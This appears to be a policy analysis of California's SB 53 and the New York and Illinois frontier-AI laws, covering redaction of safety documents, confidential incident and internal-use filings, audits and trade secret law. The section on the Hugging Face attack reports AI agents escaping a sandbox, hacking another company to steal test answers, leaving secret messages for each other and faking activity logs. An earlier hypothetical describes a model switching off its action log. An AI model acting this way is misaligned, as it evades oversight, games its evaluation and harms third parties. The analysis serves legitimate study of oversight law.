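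The law doesn't define "necessary", the most important word in the clause. On a strict reading, a developer may cut only as much as the purpose requires. If the name of a chemical is dangerous, the developer can remove the name but must leave the rest of the paragraph. On a loose reading, a cut is necessary if it helps protect the secret at all. The strict reading seems better, because courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the main one is transparency.

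Even the strict reading doesn't require weighing a trade secret against the public's need to know it. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so cutting a genuine one is almost always necessary to protect it, however much the missing text matters to the safety argument. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, gives the example of a new testing procedure that a competitor could copy from its basic premise. The developer could remove the whole procedure and still comply with the law, leaving readers to trust the results without knowing how the test was done.

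The second sentence of the clause requires the developer to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in any published version of the document. "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed, such as a test score or a supplier's name. "Justification" means the purpose of the redaction and why it is necessary. The clause leaves open whether a developer must show the length of each redaction and whether one note may cover many of them.

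The developer has to give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some limit is unavoidable. If a company has found that a common laboratory chemical makes an attack much easier, a note reading "name of a common laboratory chemical" would reveal much of what the company needs to hide. But the developer decides how much to leave out of the description, and the vaguest descriptions are the hardest to check.

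The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years. Without this duty, a company could destroy the only evidence of an improper cut. The law doesn't say when the five years start, though the publication date is the natural choice. The clause doesn't require the developer to give the full text to anyone during that time, and no agency has to approve a redaction before or after publication.

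SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16. Hattingh compared four state bills in September 2025 and found that those in New York, Michigan and Illinois gave officials a similar right, but California's did not.

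### An invented example

The following company, model and test are invented. A large developer is about to release a model called Larch, and its draft system card contains this paragraph:

> We tested whether Larch helps people with no laboratory training plan how to produce a toxin. Sixty volunteers worked for four hours each. Thirty used Larch with its safeguards off, and thirty used only a search engine. Experts marked each plan for toxin Q against our 40-step list. Five plans passed in the Larch group and two in the search group. Our threshold is three times as many passes as with search alone. Larch helped most with step 23. We switched off the safeguards by retraining the model on 900 examples chosen with our ranking method.

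Larch stayed below the threshold, but a sixth passing plan would have reached it. In a group of 30, one extra pass could easily be luck, so a careful reader would want to see a larger test before relying on this one.

The developer could publish the paragraph like this:

> We tested whether Larch helps people with no laboratory training to plan the production of a toxin. Sixty volunteers worked for four hours each. Thirty used Larch with its safeguards off, and thirty used only a search engine. Experts marked each plan for [cut 1] against our 40-step list. Five plans passed in the Larch group and two in the search group. Our threshold is three times as many passes as with search alone. Larch helped most with [cut 2]. To switch off the safeguards, we retrained the model on [cut 3]. We made cuts 1 and 2 for public safety. They remove the name of the toxin and the production step where Larch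 helped most, which together would tell an attacker what to ask. We made cut 3 to protect a trade secret. It removes half a sentence on how we choose training examples, a method we use in our products and keep secret.

This version very probably complies. Each cut is short and serves a permitted purpose, and the note describes the kind of text removed without revealing it. The reader can still see that the result was close. Cut 3 is the most debatable, because an expert might want to know whether the retraining removed the safeguards and whether it also made the model worse at biology. The clause still allows the cut if the method is a trade secret.

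Here is a version that fails:

> We tested whether Larch helps people with no laboratory training plan how to make a toxin. [Redacted.] Larch stayed below our threshold. [Redacted.] We have removed confidential and proprietary information.

"Confidential and proprietary information" is not one of the five purposes. The cuts also go much further than necessary, since the number of passing plans would not help anyone make a toxin. The note does not describe what is missing, although the developer could easily have described it without revealing anything sensitive.

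The developer could probably fix all this without telling the reader anything more. It could delete the two markers and the note, and publish only the sentences "We tested whether Larch helps people with no laboratory training to plan the production of a toxin. Larch stayed below our threshold." The law asks for summaries of the assessment and its results, and these two sentences arguably summarize both. Readers would no longer see that anything had been left out. The law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) advises developers to avoid excessive redaction that undercuts their disclosures, but a cautious lawyer could follow that advice by writing less in the first place.

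### Who could challenge a cut

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. Researchers and journalists who think a developer has redacted too much can complain to the Attorney General, but cannot force the office to act. A private plaintiff might sue under California's general law against unfair business practices, but would have to show a loss of money or property, which a researcher who only wanted to read a test result would not have.

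The Attorney General could argue that a document with unjustified cuts is not a "compliant document". Under section 22757.15, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document is liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. The law doesn't specify whether 30 improper cuts in one report count as 30 violations. A court might well count only one, because the offence is failing to publish a compliant document.

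Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also explain their redactions and avoid false statements. But the penalty section applies only to large developers, so SB 53 itself sets no fine for a smaller company that breaks these rules. The law also doesn't expressly let a court order a company to publish the missing text, although the Attorney General might be able to seek such an order under other laws.

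Before suing, the Attorney General would have to suspect that a cut is improper, and the only routine source of suspicion is the published note, which the developer writes. Once the office has a reason to investigate, it can use its general power to subpoena documents, and the full text should still exist because of the five-year rule. But the office may not have enough staff for this. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports an estimate of eight staff positions and about $2 million a year for enforcing the bill and handling incident reports. The Department of Justice said it could not do the work without extra funding. The estimate probably overstates what the final law requires of the department, since the legislature later moved incident reports to OES.

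Employees are the people most likely to expose a bad redaction. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are also the most likely to have read the full text, if they report a suspected violation of the act to the Attorney General. Earlier drafts gave contractors the same protection, but it was removed before the final vote. An outside tester who sees that a developer has cut an embarrassing result therefore has no protection under this part of the law, and may also have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

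The Attorney General could also use the ban on false statements in section 22757.12(e). A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban should reach blog posts and interviews, since it is not limited to the documents that SB 53 requires. It would probably cover a dishonest redaction note, such as one in which a developer claims a risk to public safety when the missing text is merely embarrassing.

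The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless claim can still break the law. In the Larch example, the sentence "Larch stayed below our threshold" is true, but the Attorney General could argue that it misleads readers because it omits how close the result was. The developer would reply that, under its framework, all that matters is whether a model has reached the threshold, and that it reported this honestly. The developer would probably win, but its case would be much weaker if it had written that Larch stayed "well below" the threshold.

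Hattingh proposes two changes to rules like these. The first would bar a developer from withholding a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still cut the text for another reason, such as public safety. The second would have developers submit their redactions to the Attorney General, who could contest them after hearing the developer's side. Similar rules already exist. Federal law can require companies to defend secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals, and California denies trade secret protection to some health and safety data.

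These changes would help most when developers write detailed documents. They would do little about a two-sentence summary and might encourage one, because a company that expects officials to review its cuts has another reason to leave sensitive material out of the draft. To work well, the changes would need to be paired with a stronger rule on what developers must write.

Hattingh also worries that the redaction clause could make later laws harder to defend. American courts treat trade secrets as property, which the government may not take without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto gave the government under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted when no such promise applied. In 2002, a federal appeals court protected cigarette ingredients from a state disclosure law even without an explicit promise of secrecy,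 because tobacco companies had traditionally been able to keep them secret. AI developers might argue that SB 53 led them to expect secrecy. Their case would be weaker than Monsanto's because they have not handed over the redacted text in return for a promise, but it could get stronger the longer they rely on the clause unchallenged.

### How the clause took shape

SB 53 began as a bill about public computing and whistleblowers, and it contained no publication duties when the Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, announced those duties in July. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said companies would publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations in redacted form to protect intellectual property. It mentioned no other purpose for redaction, though the draft's redaction clause already listed all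 five. The clause's wording was essentially final from the start, except for its name for the companies it covers.

Industry groups raised two objections to the clause. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that describing the "character and justification" of a redaction could expose business strategies or security weaknesses. The draft already addressed most of this concern by letting a developer say less when a full description would reveal the secret. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted more grounds for redaction, including one for "other confidential or proprietary information". That would have weakened the clause badly, because a company can make almost any internal document confidential by treating it that way.

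The same coalition also objected to the July draft's requirement that developers describe their safety protocols "in specific detail". It compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank putting the positions of its security cameras online, but the redaction clause would have let developers cut that kind of information. The coalition argued more convincingly that a company that publishes the exact safeguards it will use may feel bound to them after it finds better ones.

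The bill's sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Secure AI Project and its allies argued that companies were managing severe risks with no duty to tell the public how, and that the bill asked for little beyond what the companies already did voluntarily. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed and wanted to go further, comparing companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Wiener accepted amendments that would have required developers to explain why their evidence supported their results and to undergo yearly independent audits from 2030.

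The signed law omits most of these additions. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the audits were removed first and the "specific detail" standard in a later rewrite. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a September 11 hearing, attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns. The table compares the bill after the July amendments with the law as signed.

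| Subject | After the July amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Described "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Risk assessments | Results, and why the evidence leads to them | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Decision to release | The reasoning, the process and the limits of the assessments | No explanation required |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they may disclose | A summary of how far they took part |
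| Internal-use assessments | Published, with redactions | A summary, sent to OES in confidence |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Grounds for redaction | Five | The same five |
| False statements | Banned | Banned, with the good-faith exception |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated serious violations | $1 million |

In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group were still arguing that the law should exempt sensitive information from disclosure, so that companies would not have to justify redacting it. The legislature kept the requirement to justify redactions and added no new grounds for them.

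But industry got much of what it wanted in the rest of the bill. In July, the Chamber of Commerce coalition had asked to replace the transparency report with existing model cards, containing only a high-level summary of evaluations and any third-party involvement. The final law comes close to that request. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Lobbying may not be the whole explanation, because Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

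Unlike developers that wanted a weaker law, Anthropic supported the September version, arguing that without it companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, because a company that publishes a worrying test result may lose customers to one that withholds its own. But this minimum does little to stop companies from cutting back, because a two-sentence summary might satisfy it.

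The duty to publish the reasoning behind a release was the worst loss for anyone trying to judge a safety argument. Secure AI Project had linked that duty, then in section 22757.12(c)(3), to a recommendation by the governor's expert group that developers be open about the safety cases they use to justify their decisions. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted the sponsors' letter on September 12, including its praise for section 22757.12(c)(3), but by then that number referred to a different provision, which lets a system card serve as a transparency report.

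## What state agencies and auditors receive in confidence

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives two kinds of document that the public has no right to see: summaries of the risk from developers' internal use of their own models, and reports of serious incidents. New York and Illinois will require incident reports too once their laws take effect in 2027. From 2028, Illinois will also give an outside auditor the right to see the unredacted text, which California does not.

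### Summaries of internal-use risk

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule in writing. This duty covers only assessments that the developer has actually made. A company whose framework promises quarterly assessments will have something to summarise every quarter, while one that promises them "where appropriate" may have nothing to send for a year. SB 53 also sets no minimum requirements for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that without such requirements, a duty of this kind encourages companies to skip assessments or make them less rigorous.

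SB 53 also doesn't specify what a summary of a risk assessment must contain. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write code for its own training systems and finds that the model has twice switched off a log of its actions. The assessors conclude that the risk of catastrophe is low because engineers review every change. The developer could tell OES only that it had assessed the risk of the model evading oversight and found it low. This summary would be true but would omit the behaviour an official would most want to ask about. SB 53 gives OES no power to demand the full assessment. The ban on misleading statements probably covers these filings, but the Attorney General could enforce it only after finding out about the omission.

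OES must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a "specific need to know" and protect the summaries from unauthorised access. This is sensible because they may describe the weaknesses of a company's most capable unreleased model. But the law requires OES to review only the incident reports that developers send, not the internal-use summaries, so OES could arguably comply by storing the summaries securely without reading them.

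The internal-use summaries are also hard to share. OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law doesn't list the summaries. It doesn't expressly ban sharing them either, and OES might argue that a federal security official has a need to know. The more natural reading is that the summaries stay with OES. Under that reading, the Governor could read about a model that deceived its developer if the company reported an incident, but probably not if the same facts appeared only in a quarterly summary.

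Both kinds of filing are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on public access, and the legislature said the filings may contain information that could endanger public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets. The exemption covers the whole report, even the harmless parts, whereas the European Commission must release any part of a document that no exception covers. A Californian could try requesting the letter in which a developer sets its own schedule, since it isn't obviously a report of an assessment.

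A developer that made regular assessments and kept to the default schedule would have owed three summaries by October 1, 2026. Outsiders cannot check whether OES received them. At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

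### Incident reports

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority might be the police or a public safety agency rather than OES.

The law recognises four kinds of incident:

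1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

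OES must use its reporting form to ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and to ask whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, though OES can choose whether to review those reports.

The need-to-know limit does not apply to incident reports. Before passing one on, OES must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of permitted recipients leaves out the EU's AI Office and any company that a model has attacked, so neither could count on learning about an incident from OES.

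From January 1, 2027, OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Reports to the Legislature are normally public, so this will be the main way for outsiders to learn anything from the confidential filings. The report will not cover the internal-use summaries. Anonymity will be difficult with so few frontier developers. If OES wrote that a model had hacked another company to steal the answers to a test, readers would know which developer it meant. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on whistleblower complaints.

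California could stop receiving incident reports from some developers. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's incident rules, even if the federal standard does not require a report to California. Developers would still have to send internal-use summaries, because that duty is in a different section of the act.

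### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's SB 53. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, copies much of SB 53 nearly word for word. The table compares the three laws.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
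| Every frontier developer publishes | A transparency report on each new model | A transparency report on each new model | A transparency report on each new model |
| Large developers also publish | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | Safety protocols | A framework, summaries of risk assessments and a redacted audit report |
| Incidents that developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition |
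| Independent auditor who may read unredacted text | None | None | Yes, every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither New York nor California has anything like the Illinois audit. New York's regulator might be able to settle questions such as what counts as a "summary" without a new statute, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) contains a section on rulemaking authority. California's OES cannot define the term by rule, because SB 53 lets it make rules only to designate federal reporting standards.

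Illinois allows redactions for the same five purposes as California and requires the same kind of note about each redaction. It also requires developers to provide their risk assessment summaries in machine-readable form, which would make it easier to compare many reports at once.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency receives internal-use summaries on the same default schedule as OES. Illinois requires developers to report an incident to both the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. Illinois exempts all of these filings from its freedom-of-information law. Like California, it expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports but not internal-use summaries. Its yearly public reports on incidents begin only in 2029 and must also include any changes to the law that the agency recommends.

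From January 1, 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Illinois agency before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about the safety of its models. The agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will at least learn which ones accept that the law applies to them.

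The law that Illinois enacted gives officials no express right to see unredacted documents, and New York has repealed and replaced the relevant article of its law. Hattingh's 2025 finding that both states' bills gave officials this access is therefore out of date.

### What the Illinois auditor may read

From January 1, 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act.

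The auditor is therefore the first outsider in any of the three states who can routinely compare a redacted document with the original. Because the redaction rules are part of section 10, the auditor should be able to say whether each cut was necessary and whether the note describes it honestly. An auditor checking the internal-use summaries should also be able to read the assessments behind them, which state officials have no express right to see.

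The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

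The developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. It may do so to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. An auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to compare several hundred pages of test results with a published summary.

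The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. The report must also name the people who carried out the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their method and the kind of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

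The developer may therefore redact the report on its own compliance, and the officials who enforce the law receive the redacted version. They can ask for access to the report, but the act also subjects this access to redactions. The act exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena or because a developer volunteers it. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

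A compliance audit also has a narrower purpose than a review of a safety argument. In the invented Larch example, an Illinois auditor could read the results behind the developer's two-sentence summary and see that one more passing plan would have reached the threshold. But if the two sentences count as a summary and don't mislead, the developer has complied and the auditor has no deviation to report. Confidentiality might then prevent the auditor from telling anyone how close the result was.

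The audit will be more useful if a framework contains specific promises. For example, if the developer promised to repeat any test that came within one pass of the threshold, the auditor could check whether it had done so. But such checks give developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident rules had their first major test in July 2026, when news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

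The sandbox had one connection to the rest of the company's network, a service that fetched software from public libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models, including one it had not yet released, were responsible.

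Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said at the August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The first three kinds of incident were easy to rule out because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left only the category for deceptive models.

In July, Arnold and Llerena broke this category into three conditions. The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The models had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody had said publicly whether they had tried to hide this.

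The second condition is that the incident happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the attack arguably meets this condition. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED treated this condition as decisive, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording is narrower than that, and Arnold and Llerena seem to have the better reading.

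They consider the third condition the hardest to meet. The incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists in its definition of catastrophic risk. The dispute is over how much a small example of this behaviour reveals about the chance of a disaster.

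Evidence that the first condition was met became much stronger after the OES official testified. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is nearly the clearest possible case of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. With this evidence, there is a good argument that OpenAI had to report the incident, although the third condition could still defeat it.

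The definition of a critical safety incident is impractical because an agency has to decide whether an incident is reportable before anyone has investigated it properly. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may not know whether a model was deceptive until after the inquiry that the report is meant to start. Illinois's shorter deadline would not have helped, since its law uses the same definition.

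The public would also have learned nothing from a report to OES. The report would have contained a date, some reasons and a short statement, all exempt from disclosure under the Public Records Act. The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. SB 53 might still have required OpenAI to mention the attack to OES in confidence. If OpenAI later assessed what the escape meant for the risk of internal use, its next summary for OES should have covered that assessment. But the law does not define "internal use", and a developer could argue that testing a model is different from using it.

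### What OpenAI proposed and what California did next

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes two proposed changes. They would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

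OpenAI proposed to define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not a model that deceived its developer or sabotaged its monitoring without affecting another company, even though this might be an earlier warning of the same problem. The proposal also focused on monitoring and securing models, so it would do little for outside readers unless lawmakers added a duty to report what the monitoring found.

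*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Darren Kimura's argument that the changes could protect OpenAI from competition, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, also accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI had itself argued a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. The cost to small firms depends on who has to comply, and lawmakers could limit the new duties to large developers, as SB 53 already does for frameworks.

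The legislature had ten days left in its session and seems not to have adopted the changes. It did pass two other bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the hack.

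Newsom then moved closer to the position he had rejected. In September, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one SB 1047 would have required (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). On November 18, the state published its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In early December, Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027, was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026).

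At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on October 27, Bauer-Kahan said the caucus would introduce a comprehensive package of bills when the legislature returns. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) also mentions a letter in which Anthropic told Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. As of early December 2026, the definition of a critical safety incident appears to be the one OES applied in August.

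### What developers should disclose about internal use

Arnold and Llerena argue that transparency laws depend too much on the moment of release. A developer's own staff are likely to be the first to use its most capable models, and may do so with fewer safeguards. If these models also speed up the company's research, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know will grow. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie report on SB 53, want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such research could go on inside a company long before the public sees the resulting model.

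Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They would also add events that are surprising, reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or expose a failure of the company's security. For the attack on Hugging Face, they list questions that a useful report should answer, several of which come from the researcher Stephen Casper. The questions ask:

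- how hard it was to escape from the sandbox
- what instructions and incentives the models had
- how the models' safeguards differed from those on public versions
- how long the company took to notice and stop the attack
- whether earlier incidents should have warned it
- when it told the victim
- what it would change before resuming the tests

California's incident form asks for almost none of this.

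More detailed reports take more work to write, so the proposal includes ways to save effort. Developers could report on most events periodically, and in an emergency they could send a brief notice first and the details later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued that periodic reports also remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

Arnold and Llerena would send much of this information to governments in confidence, partly to protect intellectual property and avoid publishing details that would help an attacker. Confidentiality also affects how honest companies are willing to be. Under a voluntary system, a company that discloses an escape attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Developers may also look harder for problems if finding one would not cause a public scandal. The federal government is also better placed than the public or a state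 agency to act on national security.

The reasons for confidentiality are stronger for some facts than for others. A flaw in a sandbox should stay secret until the company has fixed it. The methods a model used to hide from its monitors may need protection for longer, since a later model could learn from a published description. But an attacker would struggle to exploit the date a company first noticed something odd, or the number of days it waited before telling the victim. Those facts mostly show how well the company behaved, and publishing them would carry little risk.

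Arnold and Llerena want some information to reach people outside government. They would let officials warn companies about software flaws and publish information where appropriate. They credit outside experts, including employees of rival developers, with much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Those experts could contribute only because the companies had published an account of it.

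Confidential reporting also needs officials who understand the reports and can pass them to someone who can act. Arnold and Llerena want states to share what they learn with governors, legislatures and the federal government, and want American authorities to exchange selected information with the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, which are among the most likely sources of national security information. California could easily fix part of this problem by adding the internal-use summaries to the list of reports that OES may pass on.

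## What counts as a trade secret or a security risk

SB 53 lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets and several kinds of security, and Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects much the same interests in confidential filings. Courts have applied a definition of trade secrets for decades, but there is no comparable test for security risks, so someone has to judge how much a given sentence would help an attacker.

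### The legal definition

California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, reprinted in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because the public, or others who could profit from it, do not generally know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. SB 53 does not define "trade secret", so a California court would presumably use this definition to decide whether a trade secret redaction was lawful.

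The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court under almost the same test. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, splits that test into three elements: the information is actually secret, the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. The federal text, reprinted in the textbook chapter *The Elements of a Trade Secret*, covers business, scientific and engineering information "whether tangible or intangible", so a method that exists only in an engineer's head can qualify.

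The EU's Directive 2016/943 has the same three elements, but the laws differ on information that a competitor could easily obtain by lawful means. The federal and EU definitions exclude such information, while California's leaves out that exclusion and its courts treat the point as a defence that the other side has to prove. For example, a competitor could run a public test on a released model in a day, so the model's score would not meet the federal definition, but in California the developer would at least start with a claim.

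The American and EU definitions also differ on commercial value. Suppose a test shows that a developer's filter misses one dangerous question in five. Publishing this would drive away customers, but a rival could not build anything with it, so it is doubtful that the result has the kind of value the American definitions require. A recital of the EU directive describes commercial value more broadly, to include cases where disclosure would probably harm the owner's business or financial interests. An embarrassing result therefore has a somewhat better claim to secrecy in Europe.

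The directive's exceptions for free expression and for exposing wrongdoing make up for some of this. Under Article 5, a court must reject a trade secret claim against anyone they cover, though a person who exposes wrongdoing must have acted to protect the general public interest. An employee who showed a journalist that a developer had hidden failed tests from the AI Office could invoke the exception for exposing wrongdoing, and the journalist could invoke the one for free expression. US federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it would not cover the employee's disclosure to the journalist.

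### Why publication is different from filing

A trade secret stops existing once the public knows it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, contrasts forced publication with the government taking land to build a road. The road authority gets the land, but a law that forces publication destroys the secret, so nobody owns it afterward. The company cannot get it back by winning a lawsuit later.

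A confidential filing need not end trade secret protection. Companies routinely share secrets with employees and suppliers who have promised to keep them, and courts accept this as consistent with reasonable efforts at secrecy. An official with a legal duty of confidentiality is in a similar position, but the filing is only as safe as that duty. California's trade secret act does not affect disclosure under the Public Records Act, as FindLaw shows, so filings under SB 53 stay secret largely because of that law's own exemption. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason not to publish a method but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator.

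### Applying the test to a safety document

Secrecy encourages investment because fewer companies would pay to develop an expensive method if competitors could copy it for free. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) traces this argument through disputes over automated decisions. In AI, the argument could cover many kinds of information. Hattingh includes research ideas, system prompts, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a company has achieved a particular ability. But claims over specific instructions are easier to establish than claims over general descriptions, which give a competitor less to copy.

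The table applies the definition to the usual contents of a safety document. Courts have not ruled on most of these items, so the ratings are estimates.

| Content | Trade secret claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Disputed | Outsiders can often estimate the total, but the split between stages of training could guide a rival |
| Architecture | Strong | A rival could copy design details that it cannot see from outside |
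| Data filtering | Strong for the method, weak for the fact that the developer filters | A new way to select data saves money, but every serious developer selects data somehow |
| Evaluation questions | Strong if unpublished | They are expensive to write and lose value once models train on them |
| Evaluation scores | Weak for released models | Rivals can often test the model themselves, and developers advertise good scores |
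| Safeguard design | Disputed | A cheaper or more accurate filter is worth copying, but a general description is hard to copy from |
| Security controls | Usually weak | Many are standard products, and a rival gains little from knowing about them |
| Known weaknesses | Disputed | Knowing what fails can save a rival money, but publication mostly hurts the developer's reputation |

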